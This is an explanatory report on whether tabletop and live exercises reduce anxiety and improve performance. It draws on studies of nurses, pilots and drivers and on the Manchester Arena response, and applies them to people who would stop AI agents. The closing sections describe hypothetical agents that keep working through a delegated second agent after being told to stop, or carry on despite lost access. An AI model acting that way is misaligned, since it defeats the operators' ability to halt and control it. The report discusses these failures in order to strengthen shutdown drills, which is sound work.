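Someone afraid of making an expensive mistake may put off stopping an AI system even when she has the authority and knows the procedure. An exercise could help her if it made her calmer and being calmer made her perform better. There is decent evidence that training can reduce anxiety, but much less that people perform better because they are calmer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of students, patients and nurses.

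### Studies of AI exercises

Nobody appears to have measured participants' anxiety or confidence before and after an exercise about an AI emergency. Two searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, found no such study. The first covered tabletop exercises, AI incident response, and anxiety and confidence questionnaires. The second covered roleplay, shutting down an AI system, anxiety and readiness. Both would have missed a study published only in a medical journal or on an organiser's website.

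The closest studies are about AI impact assessments, in which people work out what harm a proposed system might do. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports students' feelings about generative AI before and after a class exercise of this kind. Among the 12 students who used a US government form, average concern rose from 4.08 to 4.50. People who have just listed a system's possible harms have good reason to worry more, so the increase doesn't mean the class went badly.

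In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), workshop participants rated their anxiety and confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted for scores from before the workshop. When the subject was a chatbot, participants with AI help averaged 1.77 for anxiety and 3.80 for confidence, compared with 2.47 and 3.03 for those without it. When the subject was a medical system, AI help made no clear difference to either score, so any calming effect may depend on the scenario.

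Cybersecurity tabletops are closer in format, but the available studies surveyed participants only after the exercise, so they can't show whether anyone's confidence changed. In *From Paper to Platform* (2024), 29 of 36 trainees found a tabletop useful for practical purposes, although one recalled being "quite lost" at the beginning. In *AgentBnB* (2025), four volunteers each played a security card game alone with help from a language model, then filled in a questionnaire straight away.

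### Measuring anxiety

State anxiety is how anxious a person is at a given moment, rather than how anxious they tend to be. Researchers often measure it with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which Spielberger, Gorsuch and Lushene published in 1970. Its state scale has 20 statements about feelings such as calm, tension and worry, and people rate from 1 to 4 how well each one describes them right now. Researchers reverse the ratings for the calm statements so that higher totals mean more anxiety. Totals range from 20 to 80. A separate trait scale measures how people generally feel.

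The measured change in anxiety depends heavily on when people fill in the questionnaire. An engineer might score 50 when she arrives at an exercise, because she is about to make decisions in front of her boss, and 36 when she leaves. If she would also have scored 36 at her desk a week earlier, the exercise only relieved anxiety that it had caused.

The total score also doesn't show why someone is calm. An engineer who is calm because she knows how to revoke twenty accounts could get the same score as one who is calm because he thinks nothing will go wrong. People can also guess what the organisers hope to find and answer accordingly. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), an American review of research on school drills, raises this problem about surveys before and after a drill.

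Other questionnaires measure performance anxiety, which is anxiety about a particular task, such as public speaking or an exam. A similar questionnaire for AI emergencies might cover fear of being blamed for a false alarm.

### Stress inoculation training

Psychologists developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s to treat phobias, and later used it to prepare people for stressful work. In the first of three phases, trainees learn what stress is and how it affects them. They then learn and rehearse coping skills, such as relaxing or replacing unhelpful thoughts. Finally, they use those skills in conditions that come steadily closer to the real situation, often through imagined scenes or roleplay.

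In stress inoculation training, an engineer on call for AI agents might first learn how stress could affect her judgement, then practise a way of steadying herself, and finally order pauses in increasingly difficult exercises. A typical AI tabletop resembles only part of the last phase. It doesn't teach coping skills, and many participants attend just once. Research on stress inoculation is therefore a rough guide to what a tabletop might do, and a tabletop probably helps less than that research suggests.

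*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Many were students anxious about exams or speeches, and others included teachers, hospital patients and divers. The studies provided 70 comparisons between trained people and a control group. The effect size, *r*, is the correlation between receiving the training and doing better on the outcome, so 0 means the training made no difference.

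| Outcome | Comparisons | Average effect (*r*) | Chance that a trained person did better than an untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less performance anxiety | 19 | 0.509 | 80% |
| Less state anxiety | 40 | 0.373 | 72% |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.296 | 67% |

The last column translates *r* into plainer terms, assuming that the groups were equal in size and that scores followed a bell curve. For performance, the gap between the average trained and untrained person is

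2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) = 0.592/0.955 = 0.62 standard deviations

If you picked one trained and one untrained person at random, the trained one would perform better about 67 times in 100, compared with 50 if the training had no effect. That is a worthwhile gain, but many trained people would still do worse than untrained ones.

The performance figure is also the least reliable of the three. Its 11 comparisons come from only seven studies, at least three of them about exams. By far the largest effect, an *r* of 0.849, comes from a study of 24 students and is the only one of the 11 measured outside a laboratory. Without it, the average falls to 0.241, or about 64 times in 100. The study that seems closest to a dangerous job trained divers. It found an effect of 0.174 on anxiety and 0.050 on performance, but it had only 37 people, so either figure could easily be wrong.

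The meta-analysis doesn't show that calmer people performed better. Six of the seven studies that measured performance also measured anxiety, but the averages don't show whether the people whose anxiety fell most also improved most. Training could also have a large effect on one and a small effect on the other. The study with 24 students had the largest effect on performance but only 0.133 on performance anxiety, while a study of exam anxiety with 54 people had an effect of 0.871 on anxiety and 0.167 on performance. Saunders and colleagues suggest that reducing anxiety may be "necessary but not sufficient" for performing better under stress. Their results fit the idea that it isn't sufficient, but the researchers didn't test whether it is necessary.

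### What made the training work better

In the meta-analysis, the more sessions people had, the more their anxiety fell, but extra sessions did not improve their performance. Saunders and colleagues think this is because most of the programmes aimed to reduce anxiety rather than to improve people's skill at the task. A company that repeated a reassuring exercise every month might likewise get calmer staff who were no better at stopping agents.

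Performance anxiety fell much more among people who practised in their imagination than among people who acted the situation out (effects of 0.613 and 0.270). But acting it out improved performance more, with an effect of 0.476 compared with 0.157 for imagining. The 0.476 figure is based on only three comparisons, one of which is the study with 24 students, though the other two (0.326 and 0.529) are still well above the average for imagined practice. This is modest evidence for having participants send the shutdown order themselves, even if imagining it would reduce their anxiety more.

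Performance improved less in larger groups. The line Saunders and colleagues fitted to the data reaches zero improvement at about 15 people, roughly the size of a RAND game and far smaller than CISA's first AI exercise. With so few comparisons, the line could be badly off, especially because the study with the 24 students is at one end of it. A small group still seems safer for anyone who wants participants to improve.

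The most obvious gap is that very few of the studies had people practise under steadily increasing stress, which is supposed to be central to the method. A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covers similar training in fields such as sport and law enforcement. With an outlier removed, people who practised under pressure performed better afterwards by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers recommend adding pressure to training rather than just doing more of it, but they also call for tests of whether the benefit lasts and carries over to real life.

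Practice under pressure could prepare people without making them calmer. An engineer may learn that she can read a log and give an order while her heart is racing. An anxiety questionnaire would not measure that improvement.

### Exercises for nurses

Some of the closest research on confidence comes from disaster nursing, where researchers survey nurses who do tabletop exercises. The nurses practise setting priorities and working with others when information is incomplete. These skills carry over fairly well to judging an AI incident, but poorly to the technical work of finding and stopping agents. The studies also tend to measure knowledge or self-efficacy (a person's belief that she can do a particular task) rather than anxiety.

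*Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 90 nurses from 30 Chinese healthcare institutions. Teams worked through an earthquake, a serious traffic accident and an outbreak of an unknown respiratory disease, with 90 minutes for each. The 85 nurses in the analysis rated their own knowledge a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards, and the ratings rose in all six areas. They averaged 4.42 out of 5 on a questionnaire about satisfaction and self-confidence, which they filled in only afterwards.

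Hu and colleagues claim positive outcomes at all four of Kirkpatrick's levels, but their study had no control group, and the evidence is weaker at the higher levels. To measure behaviour, they used the nurses' opinions of the teaching, because they couldn't observe the nurses at work. To measure results, they counted disaster-nursing activities, such as courses and competitions, at the nurses' institutions during 2025. The study received ethical approval only at the end of July, so the count may include activities from before the exercise.

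Expert judges scored the teams on measures such as triage accuracy, or how well they decided which casualties needed help first, but the programme's evaluation didn't include these scores. With earlier scores for comparison, they could have shown whether the nurses' skills improved.

Ramadan, Mohamed and Abo-Elmaty (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Jennings disaster management model*, tested 648 Egyptian nursing students' knowledge and self-efficacy before and after training, also without a control group. The larger sample makes the estimate of any change more precise, but doesn't show whether the training caused it.

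Some studies have a comparison group. The review *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* includes a trial by Bahadır Yılmaz with 62 nursing students in Turkey. Thirty-two had six sessions of training in psychological first aid, and their self-efficacy and sense of preparedness improved compared with the other 30. The sessions consisted of lectures, case presentations and discussion, so the trial is evidence that teaching can raise confidence even without an exercise.

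Another review, *Training Nurses for Disasters*, describes the comparison most relevant to skill. Ghahremani and colleagues (2022) trained 40 nursing students to respond to a bioterrorist attack, using either a simulation or an ordinary workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills. This is encouraging for live drills, though the sample was small and a simulation involves more hands-on practice than most tabletops.

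### Drills that raise anxiety

Exercises can also frighten people. The clearest examples are active-shooter drills in American schools, which range from quietly locking a classroom door to full simulations with actors. According to CALO News, studies reviewed by the National Academies found between 10% and 65% of students reported negative emotional reactions. Celeste Malone, who served on the review committee, said detailed studies tend to find more harm than brief surveys. A single question at the end of an AI exercise could also miss distress.

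This research has its own weaknesses. The National Academies found only about two dozen studies, and just one, with 74 students, had a control group. Ten studies surveyed people, often thousands, before and after a drill. But the answers were anonymous, so researchers couldn't match each student's answers before and after, and some students may have filled in only one of the surveys.

The advocacy group Everytown and researchers at Georgia Tech used social media posts instead of questionnaires, collecting them from the communities around 114 schools for 90 days before and after a drill. The share that their software classified as showing high stress or anxiety rose from 28.1% to 39.9%, a relative increase of 42%. The researchers also looked at posts from elsewhere over the same period to rule out a general rise in anxiety.

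Many of those posts came from people who followed a school's account or lived nearby, so they may not have taken part in the drill. Volunteers from a gun-violence prevention group supplied the drill dates, and they may have been more likely to remember upsetting drills. The study is decent evidence that drills can disturb a community, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Very little of this evidence carries over directly to AI exercises, because children hiding from an imagined gunman are in a different position from engineers discussing a runaway agent. The evidence still suggests that organisers should be careful with realism. School staff told the National Academies that they preferred calm, routine walkthroughs to very realistic simulations. An AI company could start with walkthroughs like these and add pressure once people know the procedure, much as stress inoculation training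 is meant to do.

Exercises sometimes create pressure that the real job doesn't have. Several trainee counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) felt rushed because their simulated patients replied almost instantly. A facilitator who reads out one inject after another could similarly rush a team that would have ten minutes to check the logs in a real incident.

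Higher anxiety after an exercise isn't necessarily a bad result. If participants discover that nobody can revoke the agents' accounts, they should leave more worried than they arrived. The National Academies treat a drill's effects on mental health and on safety as separate questions whose answers may be unrelated, and organisers of AI exercises should do the same.

### Why an anxiety score might fall

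If a company's engineers are less anxious after an exercise, they may have learned something that gives them good reason to be calm, such as whom to call and how to revoke an account.

Participants may also be relieved that the session is over. Measuring anxiety a week beforehand, as Hu and colleagues did when they measured knowledge, would avoid counting the nerves people feel on arrival. Filling in the same form twice might affect the scores too, because the questions are familiar the second time and people may answer them less carefully.

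Some of the effect may come from getting attention. Saunders and colleagues found an average effect on state anxiety of 0.414 when the control group had no contact with the trainers, but 0.287 when it spent as much time on some other activity. Spending time with colleagues on something else might therefore calm people partly as well as an exercise does.

People may also be calm because they know the emergency is invented. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), a trainee who practised on a simulated client said, "I know that this person doesn't exist, and that really calms my anxiety." In *Virtual Interviewers, Real Results* (2025), 12 of the people who practised job interviews with an AI system said that having no human judge made them less anxious. One called the practice "less scary" than a real interview but expected to feel more comfortable in a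 real one afterwards.

Exercises might reduce anxiety, because a safe setting lets people make mistakes and try again. But the calm could disappear when the consequences are real. Participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) objected that rehearsing with an AI system did not reproduce the way people might panic or freeze. The same objection applies when people have only practiced shutting down imaginary agents.

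A fall in anxiety doesn't prove that training worked, though it is easy to present it that way. *Bridging Psychological Safety and Skill Guidance* (2026), on a robot interview coach, reports lower anxiety under the heading of "efficacy". Social anxiety fell from 3.31 to 2.65 among eight people, but the behavioural part of their anxiety didn't change significantly. The robot may well be good at calming people, but these scores don't measure whether anyone interviewed better.

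The most worrying possibility is that an exercise gives false reassurance. Participants in the invented exercise with 300 coding agents could leave relieved that every agent had stopped, even though somebody wrote that ending in advance. That relief might make them slower to check for active accounts in a real incident.

### How well people judge their own ability

Confidence would be a better guide if people judged their own skills well. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) found 17 studies with 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of themselves and an outside measure, such as an exam or a simulation. Thirteen comparisons showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and the other seven showed a positive relationship.

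In one of the studies, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then tried to explain them to an interviewer. Their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them. In another, doctors who thought they were better at detecting patients' hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues. Several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately, which is a particular problem for an organiser who hopes to identify prepared staff by asking them.

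The seven positive comparisons show that self-ratings can be useful. In some, trainee doctors rated themselves after performing a task and roughly agreed with observers about their general level. A participant may likewise judge herself more accurately after trying to stop an agent than after talking about it.

Training doesn't reliably bring people's confidence in line with their competence. *Does general experience affect self assessment* compared clinicians' confidence with their tested competence before and after a workshop on a medical procedure. Before the workshop, the two weren't significantly correlated among either experienced clinicians or trainees. Afterwards they were significantly correlated among the experienced clinicians, at 0.60, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

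These findings probably apply to people who would stop AI systems, and may even be too favourable to them. Doctors see patients recover or get worse, so they can sometimes find out when they were wrong. Few engineers have had to stop a group of agents that was doing harm, so most have no experience to check their confidence against.

### Why calm may still matter

An organiser could reply that skill is useless if somebody is too intimidated to use it. A junior engineer may know exactly how to stop the agents but be afraid to interrupt a customer's job or wake a director. An exercise that makes her willing to stop them has helped, even if it hasn't improved her technical skill.

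The robot experiments offer only weak support for the idea that anxiety keeps people from stopping a system. Őrsi and colleagues linked tension to leaving the robot on, but they measured tension only afterwards. The idea is plausible mainly because it matches how people behave in ordinary workplaces, where many stay quiet in front of a senior colleague.

But confidence helps only if people are confident about the right thing. The engineer who called the alarm false in the invented exercise may have been calm, because he was confident that nothing was wrong. The company needs someone who is worried about what the agents are doing but feels able to stop them. A general question about how confident people feel can't distinguish that person from the engineer.

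## Do people who have rehearsed respond better when it counts?

An engineer who feels able to stop an AI system still has to do it when an alarm sounds, perhaps months after the exercise. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying what was learned in training to a real or new situation. The best experiments on transfer under pressure put airline pilots in flight simulators, and studies of automated cars provide some evidence on how fast people can step in. The emergencies that hospitals and emergency services handle are more like an AI emergency because many people have to act together, but most of the research on them relies on people's accounts of their own performance.

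### Pilots who know what is coming

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised in training. When the team then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots hadn't met before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

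The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much training helped the pilots. They might have done far worse without it. But their perfect performance in the familiar drill did not reliably predict how they would handle an unfamiliar version of the same problem.

Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't have people practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. Most AI tabletops don't either, because anyone invited to an exercise on an AI emergency knows before it starts that there will be one. On a real night shift, the first sign might be an odd cloud bill or a customer's complaint about a locked account, and the engineer would have to work out that an AI agent was behind it.

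Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether less predictable training would help. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in total, in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten of the pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and flew the same run several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers kept changing the type of failure, its timing and the wind. Only after these pilots had met a fault once were they told what it was and how to respond. The researchers assigned pilots to the groups at random, except for three they moved to balance experience.

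Everyone then faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that gave false readings. In the main test, they flew from a different airport in a scenario nobody had practised. The right engine slowly lost power, the left one faltered briefly, and the rudder lost most of its effect.

| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway in the main test | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
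| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Ease of understanding the failures, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| Average time to name the unrelated fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Enjoyment of the practice, out of 49 | 44.7 | 43.9 |

The difference in landings is very large for half an hour of practice. If 11 of the 20 pilots would have landed on the runway regardless of their training, dividing them at random would produce a gap this wide only about once in 180 tries. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to a loss of control by adding power, which made things worse.

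Pilots who had varied practice took about as long as the other group to name the engine failure, but they understood the failures better and used the engines more sensibly afterwards. An organiser who times only the first reaction to an alarm could therefore miss most of what good practice achieves.

The pilots enjoyed both kinds of practice almost equally, so a satisfaction form wouldn't have revealed that most pilots from one course were unable to land on the runway. The better-prepared group looked worse during practice because it took longer to work out what had failed. A company that judges its exercises by how smoothly they run could easily choose the wrong kind.

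The groups did not differ significantly in how well they handled the false airspeed readings. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to handle surprises in general. Similarly, a team that has practised with many kinds of runaway coding agent may handle a new one well but still not know what to do when somebody steals a model's weights.

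The experiment was small, and the test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Its main result probably still holds for AI exercises, since engineers also have to make sense of an unfamiliar fault quickly, but the size of the benefit could be quite different.

An organiser can make exercises less predictable with fairly little effort by changing the first sign of trouble, the cause and the correct response each time. A live drill can be even less predictable if staff know only that it will happen some time in the next three months. Somebody might then dismiss a real alarm as the drill, so staff should treat every alarm as real until the organiser tells them otherwise.

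### How quickly the benefit fades

Skills can fade between exercises, some faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) cites research from 1971 on pilots who went four months without practice. They had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure and recognising abnormal situations.

Stopping an AI system depends heavily on both. If engineers forget at a similar rate, a company that drills once a year will have staff who are out of practice for most of the year.

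Confidence gained from a simulation can also fade. *Preparing clinicians for practice* reviewed 23 articles on simulations that prepare medical students and new doctors for being on call. All of them reported that participants felt more confident or better prepared straight afterwards. One article followed final-year students into their first months as doctors. After six months they were less confident than they had been right after the simulation, despite their extra experience. They may have forgotten some of what they practised, or real shifts may have taught them how hard the job is and so made them better judges of their own readiness.

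### Drivers taking back the wheel

An engineer supervising AI agents is in some ways more like the driver of an automated car than like a pilot. The machine does the work until it reaches its limits, and then a person who may have been only half watching has to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request for help until the person starts driving manually. A driver can therefore have a short takeover time and still crash.

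Training seems to help. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training improved ordinary drivers' ability to recover manual control. It recommends focusing training on what the automation can and can't do, so that drivers recognise when they must take over. This advice fits the pilot experiments, where understanding the fault mattered more than naming it quickly.

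Some differences between drivers may be hard to train away. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver would avoid a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, were more likely to collide. This is weak evidence about people who hesitate over a stop button, because holding back for a fraction of a second at the wheel has little in common with spending ten minutes wondering whether to wake a director.

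Practice doesn't help if the warning comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) gives an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds to a takeover request. In its tests with two real cars, the warnings came on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Drivers who relied on the warning would have had to react about five or six times faster than average. Training might make some of them half a second faster, but the manufacturer still has to warn them earlier or have the car stop itself.

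An AI company can make the same comparison before it plans any exercises. If its agents can copy a customer database in four minutes and the on-call engineer needs ten minutes to log in and read the alert, a drill that cuts her time to eight minutes won't protect the database. The company would need an automatic stop, and people could then practise deciding when to lift it.

### What the reviews of health exercises counted

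Pilots and drivers act alone or in pairs, while stopping an AI system may take a whole organisation. The largest body of research on rehearsing that kind of response is about health emergencies. In a 2017 review of 86 studies, Skryabina et al. found that exercises improved participants' knowledge, confidence and overall competence, measured afterwards. Organisations most often reported that an exercise had exposed gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies reported any long-term effect on how people did their jobs or responded to a real emergency, so it remained unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to better performance.

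A later review did little to settle this. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, selected 29 papers. Judging by the review's citations, nine used questionnaires or rating scales to evaluate an exercise, and three used an exam afterwards. A few recorded what people did. In a German mass-casualty drill, for example, 75 actors and the technicians running four patient simulators noted important times and treatments, and the evaluation also used videotapes and checklist scores. Such records are much better evidence than questionnaires, but they show only how people perform in drills.

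Mahdi and colleagues conclude there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but also that the exercises need more rigorous evaluation. The second conclusion has much better support. They also screened out papers that focused on disaster response rather than preparation, so they may have excluded some of the studies that could have shown whether preparation worked.

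Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, found that hospitals that held more exercises performed better on preparedness. Performance was unrelated to the number of recent training courses staff had attended, the hospital's size, or its years of experience with preparedness. This doesn't prove that the exercises helped, since well-run hospitals may hold more of them, but it is some reason to prefer exercises to more training courses.

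### A response that rehearsal may have improved

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The city's health services had held two large exercises two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to an invented bombing and shooting that caused 187 casualties at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals.

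For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Nearly all of the 86 people who answered the survey were from Manchester. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

The researchers claim "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Their survey doesn't support such a strong claim. People who had taken part in exercises differed significantly from those who hadn't on just one of its 18 main measures, which covered things such as training, roles, communication and equipment. They felt that their own training had prepared them better (3.61 compared with 3.06). They rated their personal response at 4.06, and the others rated theirs at 3.94. About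 nine in ten people in each group said their main role had been clear. All of these are people's own opinions, collected at least two and a half months later.

The groups also differed on three of eight further questions, about their organisations' major incident plans. More of those who had taken part in an exercise had practised the plan in the previous three years, said the response had revealed limitations in it, and understood how these would be addressed. But 79% of each group said they had followed the plan during the response.

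The comparison may also hide a real benefit, because the exercises could have helped people who never attended them. Everyone worked under the same casualty plan that night, and some staff followed colleagues who had attended the exercises. Nearly half of those in the comparison group who answered the question had also practised their organisation's plan in the previous three years.

The interviews are more persuasive than the survey because they describe particular changes. One participant had learned in the Socrates exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed who went to theatre on the night of the attack. Another described a blood transfusion problem that the exercise exposed and staff then solved. The most important change was probably the casualty plan, which was still being developed before the attack. An interviewee said nobody would have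 decided to use it that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because the plan fixed how many patients each hospital would take, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone around for beds.

So it is quite credible that rehearsal changed the response, at least in these respects. It is harder to establish whether rehearsal saved lives. Participants believed it did, but the study didn't compare patients' outcomes with those from a similar attack where responders hadn't rehearsed.

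Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. The numbers are small, and Elsa was aimed at commanders while most respondents did hands-on work. Still, this is some evidence that staff who carry out a response get more from practising it than from discussing it.

The Socrates exercise used the Emergo Train System, a fairly simple simulation that doesn't need many actors. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that such simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. An AI company might similarly learn a good deal by rehearsing with a copy of its control panel connected to harmless scripts.

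One staff member panicked for the first couple of minutes on the night, then found an action card and "fell into training mode". The person later said they didn't know whether it would have gone the same way if the exercise had been six months earlier.

### Exercises that found the fault and left it there

The police and fire services that responded to the same attack had also rehearsed. Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years. One of them, Winchester Accord, simulated a suicide bombing at a shopping centre about a year before the attack. In that exercise, the force duty officer, the inspector who takes initial command, became overwhelmed, and firefighters arrived 90 minutes late. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reported that firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena on the night of the attack.

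The force duty officer was also overwhelmed again. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022), Sir John Saunders, chair of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), found that the number of tasks directly affected how effective the response was. It affected who received information and what resources were available. The officer also failed to declare a major incident, and other police commanders made the error worse. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on him.

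The problem went beyond one force. Many of the failures that night had already occurred in real emergencies or in exercises, according to ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry*. The most serious example was the near-collapse of a national programme meant to help the emergency services work together.

An AI company could easily overload the person with authority to stop the system, because lawyers, customers and executives may all phone that person during an incident. A tabletop exercise will barely show this problem, because people take turns to speak. In a live drill, the organiser could have five people call that person at once and see whether the shutdown order still goes out.

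An exercise can reveal a problem that is still not fixed when the real event happens. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. They saw that many residents would have no way to leave and that huge numbers would need rescue and shelter. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, important parts of the planning, including transport for people without cars, were still unfinished. The exercise had identified the danger well, though it assumed that water would flow over the levees, not that they would break.

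In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, British ministers, officials and health staff responded to an invented influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and social care was among the weak points. By the time Covid-19 arrived, the government had carried out only some of the recommendations, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away.

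The scenario also limited what Cygnus could reveal. It began with influenza already widespread, so participants practised coping with a pandemic rather than containing one. RAND's Robot Insurgency has a similar limitation, because its agents have escaped around the world before the players learn they exist. A government that rehearsed only that scenario might improve at disconnecting water systems but not at getting a developer to stop its agents on the first day.

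Participants in exercises before Katrina and Covid-19 identified serious weaknesses, but knowing about them did little good while they remained unfixed. Fixing them might not have prevented most of the harm. Nor do these cases show that exercises are useless, since nobody knows how much worse the responses would have been without them. Requiring organisations to hold exercises doesn't ensure that they fix the problems they find. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* recounts that the American government's 2006 pandemic plan already told every state and community to conduct exercises. A regulator who wants AI companies to be ready should probably ask what they fixed after their last exercise before asking when they will hold the next one.

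### What carries over to stopping an AI system

Mass-casualty medicine is perhaps the best comparison for an AI company's on-call staff. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health workers, unlike police and firefighters, often don't practise their emergency skills in their ordinary work. Software engineers deal with crashes and outages all the time but rarely with harmful AI agents, so they too would have to rely on rehearsal.

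Authority is also divided in both fields. A developer may control the model while a cloud company controls the computers and a customer controls the accounts. The Manchester casualty plan worked partly because hospitals had agreed to their share beforehand, so they didn't have to negotiate on the night. The companies involved in running an AI system could similarly agree that, on a given signal, each will revoke a stated set of accounts without asking for further proof. They could rehearse this, and the agreement would still help if some people forgot the exercise.

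The time pressure in an AI incident only sometimes resembles that in the research on teams. An agent that slowly sends misleading emails gives people hours to think, so that research is relevant. An agent that exploits a flaw in seconds leaves people almost no time to respond, like a driver whose car warns them half a second before it leaves the lane.

The biggest difference for training may be how often AI systems change. A pilot can practise on the same type of aircraft for years, while a company may replace its models, tools and permissions every few weeks. Suppose that a shutdown procedure has *s* steps, and that each has a probability *q* of going out of date in any month. If changes to the steps are independent, the chance that the whole procedure is still correct after *m* months is

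(1 − *q*)^(*sm*)

If a shutdown procedure has ten steps and each has a 3% chance of changing each month, the chance that all ten are unchanged is 74% after one month, 40% after three and about 3% after a year. These numbers are invented, and in practice one big update might change several steps at once, so more months would pass without any change. Even so, staff who remember a yearly drill perfectly may be remembering a procedure that no longer works. They would do better to learn how to find out what an agent can access and how to cut the agent off, and to repeat the drill after every major change to the system.

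Many copies of an agent can also run in parallel. In the Delft experiment there was one aircraft, and everyone could see whether it had landed. Hospital staff have to treat many patients at once and decide whom to treat first, which is useful practice for deciding which agents to stop first. But unlike patients, agents can start other agents or run undetected on another system, so practice at setting priorities carries over better than practice at judging when the emergency has ended.

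Finally, the people who design AI exercises have little experience to learn from. Airlines can base their training on decades of accident investigations, and the 747 pilots still struggled when familiar emergencies took an unfamiliar form. The AI incidents of 2026 have begun to provide real cases, but there are still few, and the systems involved may soon be obsolete. Scenario writers have to guess what the next emergency will look like, and they will often be wrong. Varied practice is therefore even more valuable for AI than for aviation, and a good performance in any single scenario is weaker evidence that someone is ready.

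## Does talking through a shutdown show that it would work?

A tabletop exercise can show whether people agree on what to do, but not whether the shutdown mechanism works. An AI company's staff who have practised with many kinds of scenario might take only five minutes to recognise a problem and order their agents to stop. Whether the agents stop still depends on accounts, queues and network rules that nobody tests in a discussion.

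The evidence on this question comes from settings closer to AI than the research on pilots and hospitals does. Some is from software companies that deliberately break their own systems, and the rest is from incidents in 2026 in which somebody had to stop real AI agents.

### When the screen confirms a stop that hasn't happened

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an invented military logistics system. An operator discovers that the system is working from unreliable data, so he suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows that the order was received. But the system had delegated some of the work to a second agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

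In a tabletop version, the operator would say he was suspending the system, the facilitator would say the screen confirmed it, and everyone would reasonably move on. The facilitator could add an inject about the second agent, but only if she had already thought of it. A discussion can cover only the failures that someone in the room can imagine or that the organiser has scripted.

The same opinion piece proposes that people have control if they can prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In the logistics example, that time runs out once it is too late to cancel a shipment. A stop that takes 20 minutes would be fast enough for next month's supplies but too slow for a convoy leaving in ten minutes.

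### Checking that the agents have stopped

The stand-down drill is meant to catch this kind of failure. According to Homeland Security Newswire, organisations should give AI agents no access to their systems until a drill has shown that the agents will stop when told to. The drill checks activity as well as access because an agent that has lost its login may still be running, and could carry on if someone restored its access. The drill has to test the agents working as a team, because an operator who tests them one at a time would not discover that one agent can pick up a task another has dropped.

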